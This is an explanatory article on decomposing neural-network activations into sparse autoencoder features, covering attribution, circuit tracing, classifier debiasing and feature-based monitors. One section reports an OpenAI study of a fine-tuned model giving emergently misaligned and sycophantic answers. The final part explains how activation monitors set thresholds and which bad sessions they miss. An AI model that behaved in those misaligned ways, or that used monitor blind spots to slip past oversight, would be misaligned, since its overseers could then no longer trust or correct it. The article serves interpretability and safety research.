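# Monitoring, steering and designing inputs for neural networks with decomposed features

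## What a feature decomposition is and what it was expected to allow

A feature decomposition rewrites the internal activity of a neural network as a sum of parts that people can describe in words. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does from the computations inside it. The best-known early example is *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023). It split one layer of a very small language model into several thousand parts, which it called features. According to the paper, a good decomposition would let people work out what a feature contributed to an output, watch for the feature, change it, or design an input that activates it.

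### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which a standard formula converts into a probability. The model computes these scores through one or more layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, the activation vector x, at every token. Each number is the activity of one neuron, so a layer with 512 neurons produces a vector of length 512.

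In its summary of the work, Anthropic pointed out that researchers know the exact arithmetic of a trained network and can record, silence or stimulate every neuron in it. They still cannot say why the arithmetic produces the network's behaviour. Examining neurons one at a time does not explain it, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older image-recognition network, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they call a unit with a single meaning monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons are of little use for monitoring or altering a model. Activity in the first neuron, for example, does not show which of the four kinds of text is present,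 and silencing it disturbs the model's processing of all four.

### The superposition hypothesis

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) states the two assumptions behind the usual explanation. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, the space of all possible activation vectors. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network uses almost-perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are almost perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, a concept represented along one also registers slightly on others, which is called interference. Interference does little harm when most concepts are absent most of the time. For example, Korean text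 and HTTP requests rarely occur at the same token, so a network loses little by storing both on the same neurons.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the experiment behind the idea for lay readers. Anthropic researchers trained a tiny network to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons. When every feature mattered all the time, the network represented 30 features, with one neuron each, and failed at the rest. As the features became rarer, it packed them more tightly: four features into three neurons, then three into two, two into one, and later eight into three.

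Bricken and colleagues tried to train a network without superposition but gave up, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and its data contain four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The neuron that responds to two features gives the lower loss, even though the model has no superposition. The researchers therefore left the network as it was and looked for a way to decompose its activations after training.

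Researchers still disputed the superposition hypothesis in 2026. The linear hypothesis has also needed some revision. After other researchers reported features that span several dimensions, Anthropic's researchers wrote in their online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that their earlier definition was confusing. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models really consist of features or features are just a convenient description.

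### The decomposition and a toy example

The decomposition itself is one line:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

Here b is a constant vector, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i, which is zero or positive, is the value of feature i on the current input. The directions are the same for all inputs, but the values change from token to token. There are more directions than neurons, and on any one token nearly all the values are zero.

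A toy case with two neurons and three features makes this concrete. Let the directions be d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1) and d_3 = (0.6, 0.8), let b be zero, and let the values on some input be 2, 0 and 1. Then

x = 2 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

Suppose also that one logit is computed from this vector with weights u = (0.5, −1). Its score is 0.5 × 2.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.5. The second neuron's activity of 0.8 comes entirely from feature 3. Feature 2 is absent, but someone who looked only at the neurons might conclude that it is present.

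Going the other way, from x back to the values, is difficult because many sets of values produce the same x. The vector (2.6, 0.8) is also the sum of 2.6 times d_1 and 0.8 times d_2, with feature 3 switched off, and any mixture of the two solutions produces it too. Dictionary learning methods address this by choosing values with a low total. The values 2, 0 and 1 add up to 3, while 2.6, 0.8 and 0 add up to 3.4, so such a method recovers the original values. This works only to the extent that the true causes of an activation vector are few and small.

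### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding the directions and the values together is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the large one. It has two halves. The encoder computes the feature values:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix of weights, b_enc a vector of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which is how most features come out as exactly off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

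x̂ = b + W_dec f(x)

The columns of the matrix W_dec are the feature directions d_i. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity small, on average over a very large number of activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The left-hand term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original, and the right-hand term penalises the total of the feature values. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, so raising it leaves fewer features active but makes the rebuilt vector less accurate. Bricken and colleagues held every direction to length one, while Templeton and colleagues multiplied each value in the penalty by the length of its direction. Without either measure, the SAE could lower its penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to match, without becoming any sparser.

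When feature directions overlap, measuring how far x points along each one can give the wrong values, and a good encoder has to correct for this. In the toy case, x has a component of 0.8 along d_2 and 2.2 along d_3, although the correct values are 0 and 1. Bricken and colleagues found such a correction in their trained SAEs. Where two features had similar decoder directions, their encoder weights pointed in less similar directions.

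There are more powerful dictionary learning algorithms than the SAE. "Towards Monosemanticity" used the SAE partly because it can handle billions of examples, and partly because a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot read. The paper trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons, and the larger SAEs split broad features into narrower ones. The chosen number of features therefore determines how fine the decomposition is, and nobody has shown that one level of detail is the right one.

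The reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the features fail to rebuild, so the exact statement is x = b + Σ f_i d_i + e. The error is zero in the toy case but can be large in a real model. When Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% was therefore unexplained, and the model still uses that remainder. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) notes that manipulating features cannot act on the error, and that its size limits what an analysis by features can establish.

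The training loss also does not measure whether a person can understand the result. Templeton and colleagues call it a useful proxy for what they want, which is interpretable features that explain behaviour. In *Update on how we train SAEs*, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues describe a better training recipe, but they concede that they aimed only to lower the loss and had not addressed the fact that the loss is not the real goal.

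### Three conditions and six uses

Bricken and colleagues therefore stated separately what a decomposition must achieve to be useful. They set three conditions:

1. People can say when each feature is active. The description has to hold up on varied data, including artificial examples made to test it.
2. People can also interpret what a feature does downstream, meaning what happens in later layers when someone changes its value, and this agrees with the account of when it is active.
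3. The features explain a significant portion of what the layer does.

They measured the last of these by replacing the layer's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model became at predicting text. With their main SAE of 4,096 features, prediction worsened by 21% as much as it did when they set the whole layer to zero, so they credited the features with 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction. An SAE with 131,072 features reached 94.5%. They advised caution about both figures, because a model with a layer zeroed out may be an especially poor baseline, which would make the results look better than they are, and because each further gain may need many more features than the last.

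A decomposition that met the conditions, they wrote, would allow people to:

1. work out, for a single input, how much a feature added to what the layer passes on and to the activations of the layer after it;
2. watch a running network and notice when a chosen feature becomes active;
3. alter the values of some features and so change the network's behaviour predictably;
4. show that training has taught the network some particular property of its data;
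5. show that the network relies on such a property when it produces its output for a single input;
6. construct inputs that switch a chosen feature on and draw out particular outputs.

These uses were expected to follow from conditions that the paper claims to meet only in part, and Anthropic's summary expresses the hope that the work will "eventually" let people monitor and steer models from the inside. The uses also depend mainly on different conditions. Monitoring requires an accurate account of when a feature is active, but not knowledge of what the feature does to later layers. Steering requires the feature's downstream effects to match its description. An account of what each feature contributed is complete only if the reconstruction error is small. Later evidence suggests that SAEs fall short on all three conditions, and how much each shortfall matters depends on the intended use.

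### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues' first worked example is a feature for Arabic script. They decomposed the MLP, a block of 512 neurons, in a transformer with a single layer. The transformer is the standard architecture for language models. They say they chose this feature because it is easy to check. A program can recognise Arabic characters from their numeric codes, so nobody has to judge by eye.

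Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its value is above 5, so a weak activation is not a reliable sign of Arabic script.

The feature also misses some Arabic. It does not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a different Arabic feature does. When the model splits a character into two tokens, the feature normally fires only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's value and the program's score for Arabic script was 0.74. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a parallel study from autumn 2023, found the same pattern in a feature that fires only on apostrophes, though not on all of them. Removing that feature hurts the prediction of a following "s" more than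 that of any other token.

Bricken and colleagues multiplied the Arabic feature's direction through the remaining weights of the model to calculate how much it raises or lowers each token's logit. For most tokens the effect was near zero. A small, separate group with a large positive effect contained Arabic characters and the fragments from which the model assembles them. They then tested the feature on real text by running the model up to the MLP, subtracting the feature's contribution, f_i d_i, from the activation vector at every token, and letting the model finish. In Arabic passages, this ablation made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. These results are some evidence that the model uses the feature, because SAE training doesn't use the model's output, so there would be no reason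 to expect a feature that merely reflected a pattern in the data to change the logits in the right direction.

Finally, they forced the feature on. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, which has an obvious continuation, and fixed the feature at the highest value they had seen it take. They report that the model then wrote text matching the feature's interpretation, in this case Arabic script. They give sample texts but no success rate, and they did not measure what else changed.

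One hand-picked feature is weak evidence about the other four thousand. To assess typical features, a member of the research team scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The scale went up to 14 and covered both when a unit was active and which tokens it promoted. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, a wide gap, though it is based on one team member's judgment.

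The model's size is a more serious limitation. In a one-layer model, a feature acts on the logits almost directly, and doubling its value roughly doubles its effect. *Towards Monosemanticity* warned that its results were therefore less likely to carry over to models with many layers, where other layers can amplify, cancel or redirect a change. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues did find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that became famous through the demonstration "Golden Gate Claude". They could show that when such a feature activated strongly, its topic was nearly always present, but they had more difficulty measuring how often a feature fires when its topic is present.

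### Neurons, probes and steering vectors

A feature is easy to confuse with three other things that researchers read from a network or write into it. The first is the neuron, which is a single entry of the activation vector, while a feature usually spreads over many. The Arabic feature has sizeable weights on at least 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so inspecting the model neuron by neuron would not have revealed the feature.

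A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read one property from activation vectors, such as whether a statement is true. They must choose the property beforehand and collect the labels. Training an SAE requires neither, but people must work out afterwards what its features mean. The direction that makes the best probe can also differ from the feature's direction. *stefanhex's shortform* cites an earlier paper on how models represent truth for the lesson that logistic regression, a common way to train probes, finds imperfect feature directions but makes better probes.

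The toy case shows how both can be true. Suppose feature 2 never occurs and we want to read off feature 3. The weights (0, 1.25) give the correct value, 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, regardless of feature 1's value. Feature 3's own direction, (0.6, 0.8), gives 2.2 because it also picks up part of feature 1. So (0, 1.25) is the better probe, but adding it to the activation vector would switch on feature 2 and leave feature 3 unchanged.

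A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations as it runs to change its behaviour. They often make one by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt. The result contains every difference between the two prompts, including any the researchers didn't want. In the toy case, subtracting the activations for an input with feature values 1, 0 and 0 from those for the input with values 2, 0 and 1 gives (1.6, 0.8), which mixes features 1 and 3 in equal parts.

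A feature direction can itself serve as a steering vector, ideally a cleaner one. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda at Google DeepMind tested this on GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. They used an SAE to decompose a known steering vector for anger, the difference between the activations on "Anger" and on "Calm". A single anger feature steered better than the original vector. They also decomposed a vector for weddings, but could interpret only some of its parts, and the version they rebuilt from features steered slightly worse than the original.

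## How much a feature contributed on one example

The first use that Bricken and colleagues listed is working out how much a feature added to what the network computed on one input. This amount is the feature's contribution, which many papers call its attribution. It helps researchers narrow the search for an explanation, because an SAE may have millions of features, and even the few hundred active on a token do not all affect what the model writes next.

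### The exact case

When an output depends linearly on the activation vector, the contribution follows directly from the decomposition. A logit computed with weights u is the dot product u·x: multiply each entry of x by the matching entry of u and add up the results. Substituting x = b + Σ f_i d_i + e gives

u·x = u·b + Σ f_i (d_i·u) + u·e

The contribution of feature i is f_i (d_i·u). The value f_i depends on the input. The other factor, d_i·u, is the amount by which one unit of the feature raises this logit, and it is the same on every input. In the toy example, where x = (2.6, 0.8) and u = (0.5, −1), the contributions are:

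- feature 1: 2 × 0.5 = 1.0
- feature 2: 0 × (−1) = 0
- feature 3: 1 × (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 1) = −0.5

The contributions add up to the logit of 0.5 because b and e are zero here. Feature 3 lowered the logit, and setting that feature to zero would raise the logit to 1.0, as the formula predicts.

The result is exact only for a given decomposition. Under the alternative solution for x, with values 2.6, 0.8 and 0, feature 1 contributes 1.3 and feature 2 contributes −0.8. These also add up to 0.5, so the sum cannot show which decomposition is right. Any mistake in the feature values carries over to the contributions. The error's share of the logit, u·e, cannot be described in terms of features.

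### Features that are active or predictive but contribute little

Even a strongly active feature contributes nothing to a logit if its direction is perpendicular to u. In the toy example, a feature pointing along (2, 1) would leave the logit unchanged whatever the feature's value, because 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found large differences of this kind in two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They picked features whose directions raise the logits of a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". For 100 of these features in each layer they tested, they took the text that activates the feature most strongly, ablated the feature, and measured how much the logit of its top token changed. As a control, they ablated another feature of similar size that was active at the same position but whose direction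 did not raise the logits of a coherent group of tokens. The median change, depending on the layer, was 0.8 to 7.1 for the chosen features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. The comparison favours the chosen features, because a feature's contribution depends on which output is measured, and each test measured the logit of the chosen feature's top token. A control feature may have affected other tokens, or the attention of later layers.

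A feature can also predict an error without contributing to it. For example, a feature that is active on difficult questions will be active before many wrong answers, even if it does not push the model towards any of them. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, examined this difference on multiple-choice questions, where researchers can measure a model's preference as the margin between the logit of the correct answer's letter and the highest logit of any wrong letter. They tested the 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 on eight datasets, which include common sense, science, medicine and fact-checking. To separate knowledge from formatting, they presented each question in three prompt templates and several answer orders, which produced about 1.47 million prompts.

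The feature values did predict errors. Classifiers that used their values at the last token of the prompt reached a mean AUROC of 0.715. AUROC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The researchers then looked for features that might cause the errors. They scored how much each feature depended on four artifacts: the letter of the correct answer, the prompt template, the order of the answers, and the topic or wording of the text. They discarded any feature that ranked above the 80th percentile on at least one of these, and filtered the rest by how often and how consistently they were informative. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed. The researchers selected 55 of the best 300 using f_i (d_i·u), where u is the difference between the weights for the correct letter and those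 for the strongest wrong letter. Finally, they changed one feature at a time on questions held back for testing, either setting it to zero, setting it to its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations.

The effects were small. Editing the selected features on the tokens of the question or the answer options moved the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen active features. The edits corrected 0.189% of the answers that had been wrong, compared with 0.058% for the random features. In about 41,000 trials, they made 35 wrong answers right and 36 right answers wrong. At the last token of the prompt, the selected features moved the margin less than the random ones did.

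Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting hallucinations from SAE features. Its features predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775 and moved the margin by 1.76 on average, far more than the others. But 95.5% of them failed the artifact test, and editing them did not correct detectably more answers. Randomly chosen sets of 100 features predicted errors almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.761, so good prediction is very weak evidence of which features matter. The study covers only small models and edits one feature at a time, so it could have missed a cause spread over many features.

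### Estimates for nonlinear networks

In a deep model, most features influence the logits only through later layers, which are not linear. The slope d_i·u then changes with the values of all the other features, and no single formula gives the one correct contribution. Researchers use three estimates. With y as the output and f_i as the value of feature i, they are:

- **Ablation:** y minus the output after setting f_i to zero
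- **Gradient times value:** f_i × ∂y/∂f_i, where ∂y/∂f_i is the slope of y as f_i changes slightly
- **Integrated gradients:** f_i times the average slope along a path on which the feature values grow together from zero to their actual size

If y is linear, all three equal f_i (d_i·u). Otherwise they can disagree, as three small functions show.

| Output and feature values | y | Ablation | Gradient times value | Integrated gradients |
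|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = max(f_1, f_2), both 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| y = f_1 × f_2, both 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| y = min(f, 1), f = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The maximum represents two features that back each other up. Ablating either one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the full output, and someone who relied on ablation would conclude that neither matters. Ablating both lowers the output to zero. (The slope of a maximum is undefined at a tie, and the table splits it evenly. If f_1 were slightly larger, both gradient methods would give it all the credit.)

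The product represents a conjunction, in which the output needs both features. Removing either feature removes the whole output of 1, so the two ablation effects sum to 2. Each effect correctly measures what would happen without that feature, but the effects cannot be treated as shares of a total. Integrated gradients do add up to the total change in y, because they are computed as both features increase together.

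The minimum represents saturation. At f = 3 the output is at its ceiling, so a slight change in the feature doesn't change the output and the slope is zero, although the feature is responsible for the entire output. The same thing happens when a model assigns a token a probability so close to 1 that it can barely rise further.

Despite this weakness, researchers often use the gradient because it takes less computation than ablation, which needs a separate run of the model for each feature. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that two forward runs and one backward run yield the gradient estimate for every feature at once. They compared this estimate with true ablation effects in Pythia-70M, a very small open language model, and found it accurate except in the earliest parts of the network, where it was too low. They therefore used integrated gradients, averaging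 the slope at ten points. This method is also approximate. For the minimum at f = 3, four of the ten points lie below the ceiling, which gives 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 instead of 1.

All three methods also need a baseline. Zero is natural for a feature that is usually off, but researchers may instead use the feature's average value or its value on a contrasting input. For instance, Marks and colleagues compare "The teacher" with "The teachers" to find what makes the model prefer "is" or "are". Features that respond to school vocabulary have similar values on both inputs, so they receive little credit. In the toy example, feature 1 contributes 1.0 against a baseline of zero, but it would contribute nothing against an average value of 2.

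### Transcoders

A gradient has a further drawback when an MLP, the block of neurons in each layer, lies between two features. The gradient through the MLP depends on which neurons are active, so a result for one input may not hold for another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps to activate a feature in a later layer. An experiment on one text can show this, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature.

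Their solution is to replace the MLP with a transcoder. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it receives the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ f_i

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. A feature's encoder weights, w_i, determine when it activates, and its direction d_i is what it adds to the running total of activations that later layers read. The contribution of feature i to the input of a later feature j at the same token, leaving out routes through other features and attention, is then

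f_i (d_i·w_j)

This is the exact formula again, with the later feature's encoder weights in place of u. Only f_i changes between inputs, so d_i·w_j describes the connection on all inputs.

The weights alone can therefore show what a feature responds to. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder weights of one feature in GPT-2 small by the vectors that represent each token. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all fragments of European surnames. To check whether transcoder features are harder to interpret than SAE features, they also ran a blind test on 50 of each, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

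The drawback is that the formula describes the transcoder rather than the original MLP. If the MLP reaches a similar output in a different way, the contributions are exact for the transcoder but don't describe the model's own computation.

### Attribution graphs

To trace the chain of contributions from the prompt to the output, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. The nodes are features, tokens, errors and possible outputs, and each edge represents one node's contribution to another. The method has six steps.

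1. **Build a replacement model.** The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then use it in place of the MLPs. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, they trained up to 30 million features.
2. **Fit it to one prompt.** At every layer and token they add an error node, which is the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and the factors by which the model rescales its activations.
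3. **Calculate the edges.** With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a linear function of the earlier nodes. An edge is the value of the source multiplied by a fixed weight, and the edges entering a feature add up to its input.
4. **Prune the graph.** A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
5. **Group and label.** The researchers read texts on which the remaining features are active, label them, and merge those that play the same role.
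6. **Intervene.** They suppress or activate groups of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

To decide which nodes to prune, the researchers measure each node's influence on the output, including its indirect influence through other nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to one. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, A² covers the paths with two steps, A³ those with three, and the sum A + A² + A³ + … equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%. Because the calculation ignores signs, two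 strong contributions that cancel out both count as influential.

After the second step, the replacement reproduces the original model's output on the prompt exactly. This is weak evidence for the explanation, since the error nodes make up any difference. Without them, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, in a test that left out tokens the original predicted with at least 80% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test with interventions. They found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and how much ablating the first feature affected the second in the original model. When they made the same change in the replacement and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably after several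 layers, so graphs may be less reliable about links that span many layers.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or memorised it from similar sentences.

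The graph contains the two-step route. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals, which the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both lead to a group labelled "say Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut, so the model appears to use the two-step route and the shortcut at once.

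They then suppressed one group at a time in the real model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but not the Texas features. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

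In the most convincing test, the researchers first identified features for California on a version of the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Then, on the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin alone would not explain this answer. Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

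Some of the other measurements are less informative than they look, because the intervention holds the earlier layers at their altered values, so direct effects within those layers automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which do not automatically agree with it.

They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to quantify precisely, and it depends on their own judgement of what counts as insight. The published examples come from the successes, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

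These failures come largely from how the graphs are built. Because the method freezes attention, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, whose correct answer, 1945, is option B. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to the letter B in the prompt but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In another case, a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

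Third, this measure misses the effect of inactive features. The contribution f_i (d_i·u) is zero whenever f_i is zero, but a feature's absence can determine the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote a refusal to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan has to include the inactive refusal features. Researchers found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

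Anthropic has since released the method as an open-source library, *circuit-tracer*. According to its PyPI page, the library calculates and displays the graph for a model with trained transcoders, and lets users test the graph by setting features to any value. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a site for browsing features.

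### Removing gender from a classifier

Contributions had already proved useful for a practical repair in 2024. Marks and colleagues decomposed the attention outputs, MLP outputs and running activations of every layer of Pythia-70M, estimated each feature's effect on a chosen behaviour, and kept the features and error terms whose effects exceeded a threshold, which together they call a sparse feature circuit. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. This comparison favours the features, because each error term counts as one node although it may contain a lot of information. Removing the error terms for the running activations severely disrupted the model.

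They then used such a circuit to correct a classifier trained on the model's activations to sort short biographies into professors and nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the labels didn't distinguish the two, and the classifier learned mostly gender. Before the correction, its answers on balanced test data matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time.

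To repair the classifier with SHIFT, Marks and colleagues calculated which features contributed to its output. A person then inspected those features and judged which were irrelevant to profession, and the researchers ablated the irrelevant ones. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, while agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Retraining the classifier after the ablation raised accuracy on profession to 93.1%, about the same as that of a classifier trained on balanced data. Ablating neurons instead of features gave an accuracy of only 75.5%, even though the researchers used balanced labels to choose the neurons.

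Contributions reduced a vast number of features to a list that one person could read. This was still a favourable test, because the model was very small and a person could easily recognise the signal as irrelevant.

The quality of the SAE also matters. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with an SAE specialised for the subject area and reported 88.5% for the worst group, compared with 76.0% for a general SAE. It attributes the gain to features that captured information previously left in the error terms. However, the SAE may not explain the whole difference, because the specialised version selected features automatically using balanced data, whereas Marks and colleagues obtained the 76.0% using human judgement.

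### Explaining misaligned completions

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI used contributions to find out why a model sometimes behaves badly. Their colleagues had trained the model to give inaccurate health information, and it then behaved badly on unrelated subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. On some prompts the model gave an acceptable answer one time and a misaligned answer another, and they collected 35 such pairs of answers.

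With an SAE of about 2 million features, ablating each one was too expensive, so they used a gradient estimate. For one token of the prompt it is

−(g·d_i) ((x − x̄)·d_i)

Here x̄ is the average activation vector over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss, which falls as the completion becomes more probable. The estimate is positive when the activity along d_i differs from its average in a way that makes the completion more likely. They averaged the estimate over the prompt for each answer, then subtracted the acceptable answer's average from the misaligned answer's. This largely cancels out features that help produce any fluent answer and leaves those that favour the misaligned one.

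Two simplifications affect what the scores mean. The formula assumes a roughly constant slope, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that this approximation is poor on a plateau, as y = min(f, 1) illustrates. The formula also replaces the feature value f_i with the component of x along d_i. In the toy example, this component is positive even for feature 2, which is off. A feature may therefore receive credit for the activity of other features with similar directions.

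They therefore steered with each of the 100 highest-scoring features separately and had GPT-5 grade the answers. They suppressed the feature in the misaligned model, or activated it in a model without the problem. For comparison, they also tested the 100 features whose average activity differed most between the two models. More of the features chosen by contribution changed the amount of misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second study, which used 148 pairs of answers to examine a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. Steering shows that a feature can produce or reduce a behaviour, which supports the ranking but does not confirm how much the feature contributed to the original answers.

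The same feature ranked first in both studies. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than steering with any other feature tested. It is most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments, and the tokens it promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature and leave open why one feature can drive two such different behaviours.

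## When a feature's activation counts as a detection

A monitor reads a model's activations while the model is running, whereas researchers usually work out contributions after the model has produced its output. The monitor raises an alarm when the activations contain signs of something the operators want to know about, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. A feature seems suited to this because its value should rise when its subject is present. Since that value is a number and an alarm is a yes-or-no decision, the operators have to choose how high the value must be, and at how many tokens, before it counts as a detection.

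### Score, pooling rule and threshold

A monitor usually judges a whole session, meaning one conversation or one run of a task. It has three parts:

1. a score s_t for each token t, which for a monitor built on one feature is the feature's value f_i at that token;
2. a pooling rule that turns all the scores in a session into one number S, for example the highest score, the average, or the score at the last token;
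3. a threshold τ. The monitor raises an alarm if S > τ.

Two rates describe how well the monitor works:

- true positive rate = bad sessions that trigger an alarm ÷ all bad sessions
- false positive rate = harmless sessions that trigger an alarm ÷ all harmless sessions

The false negative rate is the share of bad sessions that the monitor misses, or one minus the true positive rate. Raising the threshold can only lower the true and false positive rates or leave them unchanged, so operators accept more missed sessions in exchange for fewer false alarms. AUROC, which Nourbakhsh and colleagues used to evaluate predictions of wrong answers, covers all thresholds at once because it depends only on how often bad sessions score higher than harmless ones.

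The toy example with two neurons and three features shows why a monitor needs a threshold above zero. A simple score for feature 2 is the projection of x on its direction, x·d_2. Because d_3 overlaps with d_2, this score equals f_2 + 0.8 f_3. On the original input, with feature values 2, 0 and 1, it reads 0.8 although feature 2 is absent. A threshold of 1 removes this false reading, but it has other effects:

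| Feature values | Feature 2 present? | x·d_2 | Result with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | no | 0.8 | correctly silent |
| 0, 1.5, 0 | yes | 1.5 | correct alarm |
| 0, 0.5, 0 | yes | 0.5 | missed |
| 0, 0, 2 | no | 1.6 | false alarm |

If feature 3 never exceeds 2, a threshold of 1.6 prevents every false alarm. The monitor then misses feature 2 whenever it occurs alone at a value of 1.6 or less.

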